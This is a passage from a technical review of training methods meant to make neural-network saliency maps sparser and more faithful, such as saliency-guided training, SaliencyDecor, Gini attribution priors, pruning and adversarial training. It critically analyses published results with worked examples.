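Masking both features incurs a much smaller penalty than masking either one, because their effects nearly cancel. The penalty applies to the masked features as a group, so it can leave individual gradients unchanged, or even enlarge one, as long as they offset each other. When both features are masked, the change in the logit depends only on the sum of their weights, so gradient descent lowers both weights by the same amount. The weights could go from 0.3 and −0.2 to 0.25 and −0.25, where the penalty is zero and the gradient with respect to $x_3$ is larger in magnitude than before.

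In practice, other training examples have different values for $x_2$ and $x_3$, so the same weights won't cancel everywhere. Random replacement values also make cancellation harder. If each masked feature gets an independent random value with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the expected squared change in the logit of a linear model is

$$\Big(\sum_{i \in M} g_i\,(m - x_i)\Big)^2 + v \sum_{i \in M} g_i^2$$

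where $M$ is the set of masked features and $g_i$ is the gradient of feature $i$. For random values between 0 and 1, $m = 0.5$ and $v = 1/12$. With weights of 0.3 and −0.2, the first term is 0.0025 and the second is 0.0108. With 0.25 and −0.25, the first term vanishes but the second only falls to 0.0104. It reaches zero only when both gradients are zero.

The second term is the squared-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, applied to a mask determined by the network's own gradients. Saliency-guided training probably works because it shrinks the gradients that are already small and leaves the large ones to the task loss.

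However, the factor $p(1-p)$ makes the penalty weak when the network is confident, since it falls from 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 to about 0.01 at 0.99. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. Doubling all three weights in the example lowers the KL divergence for removing $x_2$ from 0.0047 to 0.0032, even though it doubles every gradient of the logit. The relative scores in the logit's map stay the same, so the map is no sparser.

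### Early rankings can reinforce themselves

The algorithm recomputes the ranking at every step, but each ranking depends partly on earlier ones. A feature with a small gradient is likely to be masked, and the network then learns to give the same output without it. This makes the feature's gradient smaller, so it will probably be masked again. At the start of training the weights are random, so the first rankings contain little information about which features are useful.

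In the 5-by-5 images of Ross and colleagues, for example, both the corners and the top row identify the class. If the corners rank higher early in training, masking the top row trains the network to do without it, even though a network could use both. The resulting map would accurately show that the network depends on the corners, but that dependence would be a product of the early rankings as well as the data.

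The task loss counteracts this loop because it always uses the complete input, so a feature can still gain influence if it makes the predictions more accurate. If half the features stay unmasked, they can also easily include the few that matter in a small image. The loop should be a greater risk when $k$ is large or when the useful information is spread over many weak features.

Starting from a trained network avoids rankings based on random weights. Ismail and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning an ordinarily trained network with saliency guidance. On MNIST, this gave a better deletion result than ordinary training alone but a worse one than saliency guidance from the start. This is some evidence that early rankings didn't do much harm on MNIST, though a deletion test cannot detect useful features that the network never learned to use.

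### Results on images

Ismail and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a VGG16 on photographs of 260 bird species. With saliency-guided training, accuracy stayed about the same, going from 99.4% to 99.3% on MNIST, from 92.0% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.6% to 96.9% on the birds. In the paper's examples, the new maps have fewer specks on the background and more of their high scores on the object. Most gradients are near zero, and the highest ones are more clearly separated from the rest.

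The examples only show that the maps look better. To compare the networks quantitatively, Ismail and colleagues ran a deletion test and measured accuracy. They used only MNIST, because they trusted black as an uninformative replacement for deleted pixels there, and repeated each experiment five times. For every gradient-based saliency method they tried, accuracy fell faster in the saliency-guided network.

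With input gradients, the area under the accuracy curve was 3360.4 for ordinary training, 2258.8 for fine-tuning and 1817.6 for saliency guidance from the start. Judging by the scale, both axes probably run from 0 to 100, so the areas correspond to average accuracies of about 34%, 23% and 18%. Saliency guidance from the start greatly improved the deletion score, and fine-tuning achieved about 70% of that improvement.

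It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from ranking the pixels. An MNIST image is mostly black, so replacing half of its pixels with random values fills much of the background with grey specks. The network learns to recognize digits in noisy images however the pixels are chosen, and Smilkov and colleagues had already found that training on noisy images makes gradient maps sharper. The natural control is to keep the KL term but mask pixels at random. If that network did as well, the saliency guidance would be unnecessary.

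### Results on text

For text, Ismail and colleagues trained LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word, on film reviews, FEVER and e-SNLI. On film reviews, saliency guidance raised the comprehensiveness of input gradients from 0.200 to 0.240, meaning that removing the selected words lowered the predicted probability by 24 percentage points instead of 20, averaged over several numbers of removed words. Sufficiency, the drop in probability when only the selected words are kept, improved from 0.042 to 0.013. Accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.8%, a difference of about two reviews in a test set of only 200.

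The training loss directly rewards a network for keeping its output when low-scored words are missing. Sufficiency measures nearly the same thing, so the gain in sufficiency is harder to interpret than the modest gain in comprehensiveness. On FEVER and e-SNLI, random rankings had better sufficiency scores than the saliency methods, so those scores are little evidence that the maps identify the words the network needs.

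Part of the problem may be that the e-SNLI texts are short. They average 16 tokens, so the top 5% is less than one token and the top 20% is only about three. Even with a perfect saliency map, the task is hardly possible with so few words.

### What the training costs

On CIFAR-10, one pass through the training data took 24 seconds with ordinary training and 75 seconds with saliency guidance. This roughly threefold increase is expected, because an ordinary step runs the network forward and backward only once. A saliency-guided step needs a second forward and backward run to compute the input gradients and a third for the masked copy.

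Saliency-guided training took about as many passes as ordinary training, averaging 124 compared with 118. At those speeds, a full run would take about two hours and 35 minutes with saliency guidance and 47 minutes without it. Fine-tuning took only 70 passes, so it requires less compute for someone who already has a trained network. Making predictions afterwards takes the same amount of compute, since the trained network has no extra parts.

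Finding a suitable $k$ for a new kind of data may require training several networks. Ismail and colleagues used the same value for all their image datasets, but their values ranged from 2% to 90% across a set of artificial time-series tasks.

### Tests by other groups

Guesmi and colleagues tested whether saliency-guided networks resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image chosen to cause a wrong prediction. They trained their own networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and averaged the results of five runs. On MNIST, an attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.25 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 27.88%. Under the same attack, a saliency-guided network's accuracy was 51.79% when training masked 30% of the pixels and 44.29% when it masked 50%. On CIFAR-10, saliency-guided training raised accuracy under a much weaker version of the attack by more than 20 percentage points.

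These results support the idea that the training makes the output less sensitive to many pixels, but they need some caution because all three attacks that Guesmi and colleagues used follow the network's gradients. If training flattens the function near the training images, the gradients give these attacks less guidance, so they may fail even when a different attack would succeed. It is also odd that, under a stronger attack on MNIST, the network with adversarial training was less accurate (8.33%) than the ordinary network (16.36%), since adversarial training is meant to provide resistance.

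Guesmi and colleagues compare the saliency maps only by eye, and the maps they print come from ordinary training, adversarial training, and their own combination of adversarial and saliency-guided training. Their experiments therefore aren't a replication of the interpretability results. They also reverse the two outputs in the KL term. This makes little difference when the outputs are close, since both versions have the same approximation, but it matters when masking changes the prediction a lot.

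Their combination first perturbs the image and then masks the features with low gradients. *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (2022) had combined the two methods in the reverse order for medical images, to prevent networks from learning shortcuts that fail at new hospitals. In *Quantized and Interpretable Learning Scheme for Deep Neural Networks in Classification Task*, Maleki, Lavaei and colleagues (2024) applied saliency guidance to networks that store weights and activations at low precision to save memory. They report that the networks stayed accurate on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and became more interpretable. These studies show that saliency guidance is easy to combine with other training methods, but they provide little further evidence that it makes saliency maps more faithful.

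### Changing how much to mask

Karkehabadi, Homayoun and Sasan (2023), in *SMOOT*, question using the same $k$ for every image. They removed pixels from CIFAR-10 test images, starting with those that had the highest gradients in an ordinary network. The network's predictions got steadily worse for most images, but for 16% of them the predictions improved at first. They suggest that the network was relying on irrelevant pixels in those images, and that the best number of pixels to mask depends on the size and position of the object.

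SMOOT therefore gives each image its own share of masked pixels, which starts at 50% and can move between 20% and 80%. If masking raises the top class probability, the algorithm tends to mask more of that image in the next round, and less if masking lowers it. The rule also gives some weight to the average change in the next four highest probabilities. It doesn't check whether the most probable class is correct, so masking that makes a wrong prediction more confident can also increase the share.

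The experiment doesn't quite support this design. Karkehabadi and colleagues got the 16% figure by removing the pixels with the highest gradients, but SMOOT, like the original method, masks those with the lowest. The best number of low-gradient pixels to mask may still vary between images, but this would need its own test.

HLGM, a 2024 method from some of the same researchers, aims to improve accuracy by masking both high and low gradients. In *SaliencyDecor*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026) group HLGM with SMOOT as more adaptive forms of masking, but argue that neither solves the deeper problem of correlated features inside the network.

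### Masking with decorrelated features

These features are the numbers that a hidden layer computes from the image, and several may carry nearly the same information. Karkehabadi and colleagues argue that gradients then spread over these redundant features instead of concentrating on the informative ones, and that this makes the saliency map blurred and unstable.

SaliencyDecor removes the correlations with a procedure called ZCA whitening. Let $Z$ be a table with one row for each of the $d$ hidden features and one column for each of the $m$ images in the batch. The whitened table is

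$$\tilde{Z} = \Sigma^{-1/2}(Z - \mu \mathbf{1}^\top)$$

where $\mu$ contains the average of each feature, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. Afterwards, each feature has a variance of 1 and no correlation with the others. Other forms of whitening do this too, but Karkehabadi and colleagues chose ZCA because it preserves the orientation of the original features. To save computation, they whiten the features in groups of 64, which leaves correlations between different groups.

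The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(X)\,\|\,f_\theta(\tilde{X})\big) + \lambda\,\|\tilde{Z}^\top \tilde{Z} - I\|_F$$

The first two terms are the task loss and the consistency term of saliency-guided training, with $\alpha = 0.1$. SaliencyDecor masks 25% of the input instead of 50%. The third term, with $\lambda = 0.01$, is meant to penalize any remaining correlation. $I$ is the identity matrix, and the norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the layout that Karkehabadi and colleagues define, $\tilde{Z}^\top \tilde{Z}$ compares pairs of images, but decorrelation requires comparing pairs of features, so they probably used the transposed layout in practice.

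Their explanation for noisy maps has a gap, because redundancy inside the network doesn't by itself blur the map of the input. Suppose two hidden features $h_1$ and $h_2$ are exact copies, and the output is $w_1h_1 + w_2h_2$. The gradient with respect to the hidden features is spread over both, but the input gradient is $(w_1 + w_2)$ times the gradient of either copy, so it is the same however the network divides the total weight between them. If the two features are correlated but depend on different pixels, as detectors for the corners and the top row would be in the 5-by-5 images, the map does spread over more pixels. That spread is correct, because the network uses all of them. Decorrelation might still improve the maps for another reason, such as its effect on training.

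The description of the masking step is also inconsistent. In the text, Karkehabadi and colleagues rank the input features by $|\nabla_X f_\theta(X)|$, the absolute gradient of the output with respect to the input. In their algorithm summary, they instead take the absolute gradient of the task loss with respect to the whitened features and project it back to the input, without defining the projection. The two procedures can rank pixels differently. For example, taking absolute values at the hidden layer discards the signs that would let positive and negative effects on a pixel cancel. Anyone reproducing SaliencyDecor would have to guess which ranking produced the results.

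### What SaliencyDecor improved

*SaliencyDecor* includes one deletion test, on MNIST. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 5353 for ordinary training, 4459 for saliency-guided training and 3707 for SaliencyDecor. For CIFAR-10, the bird images and Caltech-101, which contains photographs of everyday objects, the evidence for better maps consists of example pictures.

The comparison is also a partial check on the 2021 results of Ismail and colleagues. Karkehabadi and colleagues trained a saliency-guided network and again found a steeper drop in accuracy, but the area fell by only 17%, compared with 46% in the 2021 experiments. The ordinary networks also had very different areas, 5353 in one case and 3360 in the other, so the test depends heavily on the network and on details of the deletion. Karkehabadi and colleagues say they kept the training settings the same across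 experiments. If this includes $\alpha = 0.1$ for the saliency-guided network, its consistency term had a tenth of the original weight, which could explain some of the difference.

For accuracy, the results cover more datasets:

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Saliency-guided | SaliencyDecor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 73.5% | 73% | 76.4% |
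| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.6% | 92.9% | 95.1% |
| Caltech-101, ResNet-18 | 94.5% | 94.7% | 96.2% |
| Birds | 93.6% | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, DeiT-Tiny | 72.4% | 72.9% | 73.1% |

SaliencyDecor matches or beats the other methods in every row. Plain saliency guidance has mixed results, and on CIFAR-10 it lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy by more than Ismail and colleagues found. In a separate comparison with identical settings, a ResNet-18 reached 94.59% accuracy with ordinary training, 92.77% with saliency guidance and 95.12% with SaliencyDecor.

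In that comparison, SaliencyDecor beat ordinary training by 0.53 percentage points, or 53 of the 10,000 test images. Sampling alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.2 points, and accuracy also varies between training runs. Accuracy changed by a similar amount with the share of masked pixels, from 95.12% with a quarter masked to 94.75% with half and 94.96% with three quarters. Karkehabadi and colleagues conclude that moderate masking is best, but the rise between half and three quarters could easily be noise.

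They also tested decorrelation without saliency guidance, using an existing method called Decorrelated Batch Normalization. Accuracy fell 13 points to 81.40%, and they conclude that the benefit requires both components. But the drop may only show that this method didn't suit their settings. Training SaliencyDecor with $\alpha = 0$, which switches off only the consistency term, would be a fairer test.

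### Transformers and language models

The last row of the table is for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Karkehabadi and colleagues apply the decorrelation loss to the summary vector that the transformer uses for classification, but the classifier still receives the original vector. The loss they describe for this version combines the task loss with decorrelation and includes no masking, so the gain from 72.4% to 73.1% is weak evidence for saliency guidance in transformers. They also report no deletion test for this network. Ismail and colleagues applied their original method to transformers for time series, but the results on artificial tasks were less favourable than for other networks.

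Researchers have also used masking and gradients in language models for other purposes. *Token Masking Improves Transformer-Based Text Classification* (2025) describes training that masks every word with the same probability, regardless of its gradient. This removes some important words too, so the network has to learn to use the context. Saliency guidance does nearly the opposite, because it preserves the words the network already relies on most. *Saliency-driven Dynamic Token Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses gradients times inputs as training targets for a small module that predicts which tokens a language model can drop to save computation.

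*GRAIL* (2026) uses saliency in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for correct final answers. It scores each token in the reasoning by multiplying the token's embedding, the vector that represents it, by the gradient of the loss on the final answer and taking the size of the result. Tokens with higher scores have more influence on the update, so any error in the scores affects training. The training procedure treats the scores as fixed numbers, so it does not directly optimize them to be sparser.

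## What happens when sparse attributions are rewarded directly?

Saliency-guided training makes maps sparser only indirectly. Erion and colleagues instead add a term to the training loss that rewards a high Gini index, and they call this term a sparse attribution prior.

### The Gini penalty

Let $\phi_i^\ell$ be the attribution of feature $i$ for training example $\ell$. Erion and colleagues average its absolute value over all $n$ examples, which gives each feature one score for the whole dataset:

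$$\bar{\phi}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} |\phi_i^\ell|$$

The penalty is minus twice the Gini index of these scores:

$$\Omega_{\text{sparse}} = -2G = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} |\bar{\phi}_i - \bar{\phi}_j|}{p\,\sum_{i=1}^{p} \bar{\phi}_i}$$

Here $p$ is the number of features. The paper prints $n$ in the denominator where the Gini index should have $p$, but both are constants, so this only changes the scale of $\lambda$. The numerator adds up the differences in score between all pairs of features, so training lowers the penalty by pushing the scores apart. The penalty is 0 when all features score equally and approaches −2 when only one of many features has a nonzero score.

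The penalty favours a network that uses the same few features for every patient, because it averages the maps before computing the Gini index. Suppose a network has two features and uses only $x_1$ for one patient and only $x_2$ for another. Their maps, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are each as sparse as possible, but the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an index of 0. If the network uses only $x_1$ for both patients, the average is (1, 0) and the index is 0.5, the maximum for two features.

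This makes sense for medical records, where each feature is a particular measurement, but less so for photographs, because an object can appear anywhere and a network that always relied on the same few pixels would miss it. For images, Erion and colleagues instead penalized differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels.

Other methods can select different features for each input. *The Contextual Lasso* (2023) describes a neural network that takes one set of features, the context, and outputs a sparse linear model of the others. Different coefficients can be zero in different contexts, so a feature can matter for one patient and not for another.

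### Expected gradients

The penalty works with any attribution method that the optimizer can differentiate. Erion and colleagues chose expected gradients, their own extension of integrated gradients. This method averages over many baselines drawn from the training data $D$ instead of using a single one:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x_i')\, \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

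To estimate this, the algorithm picks a random training example $x'$ and a random point on the straight line from $x'$ to $x$. It computes the gradient at that point, multiplies it by the difference between $x$ and $x'$, and averages the results over many draws. A black pixel can receive a nonzero score, unlike with a fixed black baseline, because the same pixel is brighter in some training images. The attributions add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the model's average output on the training data.

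Reliable attributions take 100 to 200 draws, which would make each training step very slow. In their image experiments, Erion and colleagues used one draw per example and relied on the errors averaging out over thousands of steps. The optimizer alternates between reducing the task loss and reducing the penalty.

### Penalties on gradients and weights

It is simpler to penalize the input gradients themselves. An L1 penalty adds up their absolute values and an L2 penalty adds up their squares:

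$$\Omega_{L1} = \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right| \qquad\qquad \Omega_{L2} = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

L1 and L2 penalties affect small gradients very differently. Reducing a gradient from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the L1 penalty by 0.01, as much as reducing one from 1.01 to 1.00. The same changes lower the L2 penalty by 0.0003 and 0.0201. An L2 penalty therefore shrinks large gradients but has little effect on those that are already small, so it doesn't encourage sparsity. An L1 penalty keeps pushing small gradients towards zero. Adversarial training contains an implicit L1 penalty on gradients.

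However, an L1 penalty does not separate sparsity in each map from sparsity across the dataset. For the two patients above, each patient's absolute attributions add up to 1 whether the network uses the same feature for both or a different one for each. Erion and colleagues included an L1 penalty on the dataset-wide average of the absolute gradients, which they described as encouraging sparsity across the dataset rather than in each map. But this penalty is identical to the average of the L1 penalties on the individual maps, because the sum of the averages equals the average of the sums.

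The L1 penalty also depends on the size of the attributions. Erion and colleagues compare a model that puts weight $w$ on one feature with a model that puts $w/(2p)$ on each of $p$ features. The L1 penalty is $w$ for the first model and $w/2$ for the second, even though the second uses every feature. The Gini index correctly ranks the first model as sparser, with a value of $1 - 1/p$ compared with 0 for the second.

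Statisticians more often apply the L1 penalty to a model's weights, a method known as the lasso. In a linear model, a feature with zero weight has no effect. But a small first-layer weight in a deep network doesn't guarantee that the feature has a small effect, because a weight of 0.01 followed by a weight of 100 passes the feature on at full strength.

Another difficulty is that ordinary gradient descent makes L1-penalized weights small without making them exactly zero, as *Flexible, Non-parametric Modeling Using Regularized Neural Networks* (2020) points out. The usual solution is to add a proximal step after each update, which moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount and sets it to zero if it would cross over. Lemhadri, Ruan and Abraham (2019), in *LassoNet*, used this kind of optimization to select features for a whole neural network. They gave each feature a direct connection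 to the output and let the hidden layers use the feature only while that connection's weight was nonzero.

The Gini penalty probably leaves small nonzero attributions too, because Erion and colleagues trained with ordinary gradient descent. Someone who wanted to stop collecting a measurement would still need to choose an attribution cutoff and check the model's predictions without that measurement.

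### Predicting survival from 100 patients

Sparsity may improve predictions when there is little data. Erion (2021), in *New AI Frameworks for Real-World Clinical Prediction*, gives the example of alkaptonuria, a rare genetic disorder whose largest dataset covers only 125 patients. A flexible network can easily learn accidental patterns from so few cases, but it has fewer chances to do so if it ignores most of the features.

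To test this, Erion and colleagues used NHANES I, an American health survey from the early 1970s with about 13,000 participants. They encoded its 35 variables, including age, sex and laboratory measurements, as 118 features. The network predicted whether each person would be alive ten years later. They trained it on 100 people, used another 100 to choose the strength of the penalty, and tested it on everyone else. They repeated this 200 times with new random samples.

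Erion and colleagues measured predictive accuracy with the ROC-AUC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen person who died. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They measured sparsity with the Gini index of the dataset-wide attributions. The table compares the sparse attribution prior with each alternative. $T$ is the average difference over the 200 repeats divided by its standard error, and a positive value favours the prior.

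| Alternative | ROC-AUC ($T$) | Sparsity ($T$) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 on all weights | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| L1 on first-layer weights | 5.2 | 25.7 |
| Sparse group lasso, all layers | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Sparse group lasso, first layer | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| L2 on first-layer weights | 9.1 | 35.5 |
| L1 on expected gradients | 11.5 | 34.0 |
| L2 on all weights | 13.1 | 31.0 |
| Gini penalty on input gradients | 15.1 | 12.6 |
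| L2 on expected gradients | 16.6 | 35.4 |
| Dropout | 17.1 | 41.7 |
| L1 on input gradients | 18.3 | 40.0 |
| No penalty | 22.2 | 45.8 |

The sparse group lasso adds a penalty that shrinks all of a feature's weights together, and dropout switches off random units during training. Erion and colleagues also tried adding an L1 penalty to the Gini penalty, but this made no significant difference.

The prior gave significantly better predictions and sparser attributions than every method in the table. Both the Gini penalty and expected gradients seem to matter, because the results were worse when plain gradients replaced expected gradients and when an L1 penalty replaced the Gini penalty.

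$T$ measures how consistent a difference is, but even a small difference can produce a large $T$ over 200 repeats. Dividing $T$ by $\sqrt{200}$ gives the average difference in units of the differences' standard deviation. For ROC-AUC, this is 0.3 against L1 on all weights and 1.6 against no penalty. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the L1 network would still predict better than the network trained with the prior in about 38% of repeats, and the network with no penalty would in about 6%. The prior's advantage is therefore large over training with no penalty but modest over a well-tuned L1 penalty. All the repeats used the same survey, so they are weak evidence about other datasets.

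With the full survey, the prior improved only sparsity. In the first version of the paper, *Learning Explainable Models Using Attribution Priors*, every method could reach a ROC-AUC of 0.85, but the network trained with the prior had substantially sparser attributions at that level.

The prior optimizes the Gini index of expected gradients, so a high index shows that the optimization worked and is less surprising than it looks. The ROC-AUC is more independent evidence because it isn't part of the penalty.

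Erion and colleagues report no deletion or randomization test on the survival networks. They ran 18 masking tests on artificial data, but these compared expected gradients with other attribution methods. One test replaced features with their average values, starting with those that the map scored as least helpful to the output, and measured the area under the output curve. The area was 3.73 for expected gradients, 3.67 for integrated gradients, 0.10 for input gradients and 0.03 for random scores. This is evidence that expected gradients are a reasonable attribution method, but not that the prior makes a network's attributions more faithful. A direct test would replace the survival network's low-scored features with their averages and check whether its predictions stay the same.

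### A cheaper attribution

Expected gradients become more accurate with more draws, but each draw requires another gradient. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, avoid this cost by restricting the network. They remove the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds, and allow only activation and pooling functions for which multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. ReLU, max-pooling and average-pooling all qualify. The whole network then satisfies

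$$F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x) \quad \text{for all } \alpha \ge 0$$

In such a network, scaling the input doesn't change which ReLU units are active. The gradient is therefore the same all the way along the straight path from zero to $x$, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline simplify to

$$\mathcal{X}G_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Hesse and colleagues call this attribution X-Gradient. Computing it takes one gradient, and on these networks it exactly equals integrated gradients. The formula would fail on the saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, but that function needs constants, which the restriction does not allow.

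Removing the bias terms lowered the share of ImageNet images with the correct class among the top five guesses from 90.4% to 90.3% for VGG16 and from 92.6% to 91.1% for ResNet-50. The zero baseline also remains, so any feature with a value of zero gets a score of zero. This is reasonable for the survival data because Erion and colleagues had shifted every feature to have an average of zero.

Hesse and colleagues repeated the survival experiment with the Gini penalty and several attribution methods. Among the methods that need only one gradient, X-Gradient led to the highest ROC-AUC. Expected gradients needed about 32 sampled references to match it and did slightly better with more.

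A single reference may be less effective because the penalty uses absolute values. If a feature's attribution is +1 with one reference and −1 with another, the average is 0, but the absolute value of either one alone is 1. The penalty therefore overestimates the feature's importance, and further training steps don't remove this error.

Hesse and colleagues compared training time and memory use for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with batches of two images. Each iteration took 0.0086 seconds with X-Gradient and 1.12 seconds with expected gradients at 32 references, about 130 times as long. Expected gradients also used 14.6 GB of memory, compared with 4.2 GB for X-Gradient. However, the choice of 32 references comes from the small survival network, and an image network may need more or fewer. Erion and colleagues found a single reference sufficient for their smoothness penalty on images.

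Hesse and colleagues argue that more faithful attributions make the penalty more effective. Their results fit this claim, but they evaluated the trained survival networks only by ROC-AUC, so it is unclear whether the networks' attributions also became more faithful.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose that two features are equal in every example, as two thermometers in the same room might be. Consider the models

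$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = 2x_1$$

The models $f$ and $g$ make identical predictions on all the data. At $x = (1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, their integrated gradients attributions are (1, 1) for $f$ and (2, 0) for $g$, or (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) as shares of the total.

| Penalty | $f = x_1 + x_2$ | $g = 2x_1$ | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 on input gradients | 2 | 2 | neither |
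| L2 on input gradients | 2 | 4 | $f$ |
| Gini penalty, $-2G$ | 0 | −1 | $g$ |

The Gini penalty selects $g$, whose map is sparser. Both maps are perfectly faithful, because $f$ uses both features and $g$ uses one. The map became sparser only because the model changed. The L2 penalty would change the model in the opposite direction.

The change is useful when measurements are slow or expensive. Emergency crews have little time to gather information, and if two blood tests always agree, a model that needs only one of them is better. But the penalty would be the same for $2x_2$, even if $x_2$ came from a slow and expensive test. Erion notes that even sparse models don't account for the effort needed to obtain their features, and he developed a separate method, CoAI, to select features within a limit on time or money.

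The change is harmful when a sensor can fail. If the first thermometer breaks and reads 0 when the true value is 1, $f$ falls from 2 to 1, while $g$ falls from 2 to 0. If the second one breaks instead, $f$ again falls to 1 and $g$ is unaffected. If both sensors are equally likely to break and rarely break together, $g$ is wrong half as often as $f$ but by twice as much, so its average squared error is twice as large. Measurement noise also affects $g$ more. If each reading has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the output variance is $2\sigma^2$ for $f$ and $4\sigma^2$ for $g$.

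A sparse map can also mislead someone who wants to learn about the world rather than the model. $x_2$ gets a score of zero even though it carries exactly the same information as $x_1$, and the random starting weights may have determined which of them the network kept. A doctor could therefore be wrong to conclude that a measurement is medically irrelevant because it has a low score in the survival network.

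Real features are rarely exact copies of each other, so the penalty usually lowers accuracy on the training data somewhat as it makes attributions sparser. With only 100 patients, this tradeoff improved predictions for new people.

Erion and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG16 on ImageNet with their smoothness penalty, and the maps looked clearer under integrated gradients and plain gradients as well as expected gradients. They conclude that the network learned to treat pixels more smoothly. The agreement between the three methods makes it less likely that the clearer maps come only from a quirk of expected gradients, although all three rely on the network's gradients and could share a weakness. The network's accuracy fell from 70.9% to 69.9% after one pass through the data, and to 67.4% with further training at twice the penalty.

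### Do sparse weights give sparse maps?

Pruning makes a network sparse in a different sense, by removing weights. In September 2025, Suwal and colleagues tested whether this also improves saliency maps. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and removed the weights closest to zero. They reset the remaining weights to their initial values, trained the network again and repeated the cycle, removing up to 70% of the weights. Accuracy was 84.2% without pruning and stayed between 83.1% and 85.6% at every level of pruning.

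There is no simple reason why sparse weights should give sparse maps. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, so removing one cannot make the network ignore a particular pixel. Any effect on the map has to come from what the smaller network learns.

The maps became somewhat sparser at first as weights were removed. The Gini index peaked with about 10% of the weights removed for input gradients and about 20% for integrated gradients. Suwal and colleagues describe the results at higher levels as a plateau in one part of the paper and a decline in another. In the example images, noise returned to the background once they had removed half the weights.

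They measured faithfulness with ROAD, the deletion test that fills in missing pixels from their neighbours. For input gradients, accuracy fell faster in nearly all the pruned networks, with the best result at 20% pruning. For integrated gradients, the ROAD results barely changed up to 20% pruning and were best at 50% to 70%, where the maps looked noisier. The integrated gradients maps were sparsest at a level where the ROAD result had not improved, so pruning did not improve sparsity and measured faithfulness together for this method.

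These results come from one architecture and one small dataset. The ROAD comparison also involves different networks, and a pruned network may lose accuracy faster simply because it is less robust to altered images. Measuring each network's accuracy as pixels are removed in random order would show how much of the difference this explains.

Suwal and colleagues also used CRAFT, a method that groups image patches by the patterns of activity they produce inside a network, to examine what the networks had learned. For the class "parachute", the groups in the unpruned network mostly showed coloured canopies against the sky. These groups remained largely intact with 10% to 20% of the weights removed. By 70%, most of them mixed parachutes with unrelated textures, text and buildings, although accuracy had hardly changed. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers judged the groups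 by eye and for a single class. It fits the redundancy example, since networks with nearly the same accuracy can rely on different features.

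## Why does adversarial training produce sparser saliency maps?

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly even after the most damaging small change to their pixels. Its loss contains no term for the saliency map, yet networks trained this way tend to have sparser maps than ordinary ones. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

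where $\delta$ is the change to the input. The condition $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ means that no single feature may change by more than $\epsilon$. For each training example, the inner step looks for the change that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Finding the exact worst change for a deep network is impractical, so algorithms approximate it with one gradient step (the fast gradient sign method, FGSM) or several (projected gradient descent, PGD).

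### The linear case

In a linear model, the worst change has a simple formula. Let the score be $w^\top x$ and the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The margin $y\,w^\top x$ is positive when the model is right. A change $\delta$ adds $\sum_i y\,w_i\delta_i$ to the margin, and each term is lowest when $\delta_i = -y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which makes it $-\epsilon|w_i|$. The margin after the worst attack is therefore

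$$y\,w^\top x - \epsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

Let $a_i$ be the average of $y\,x_i$, which measures how strongly feature $i$ goes with the label. A positive weight $w_i$ adds $w_i a_i$ to the average margin, but it now also lets the attack subtract $w_i\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the weight is 2, so the attack subtracts 0.2. If $a_i = 0.6$, the weight adds 1.2, which is more than the attack subtracts. If $a_i = 0.05$, the weight adds only 0.1, so training pushes it towards zero.

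In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) proved that a single step of adversarial training shrinks the weights of a group of features, on average, if the group's average association with the label is below $\epsilon$. The further the association is below $\epsilon$, the more the weights shrink. The theorem assumes that the group is independent of the other features once the label is known. It doesn't describe the final weights, which are harder to analyse.

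Adversarial training differs from an ordinary L1 penalty because its penalty on the weights is inside the loss, not added to it. With the usual logistic loss, an example that keeps a large margin even after the attack has almost no influence on the weights, so training pushes the weights towards zero less strongly as more examples reach that margin.

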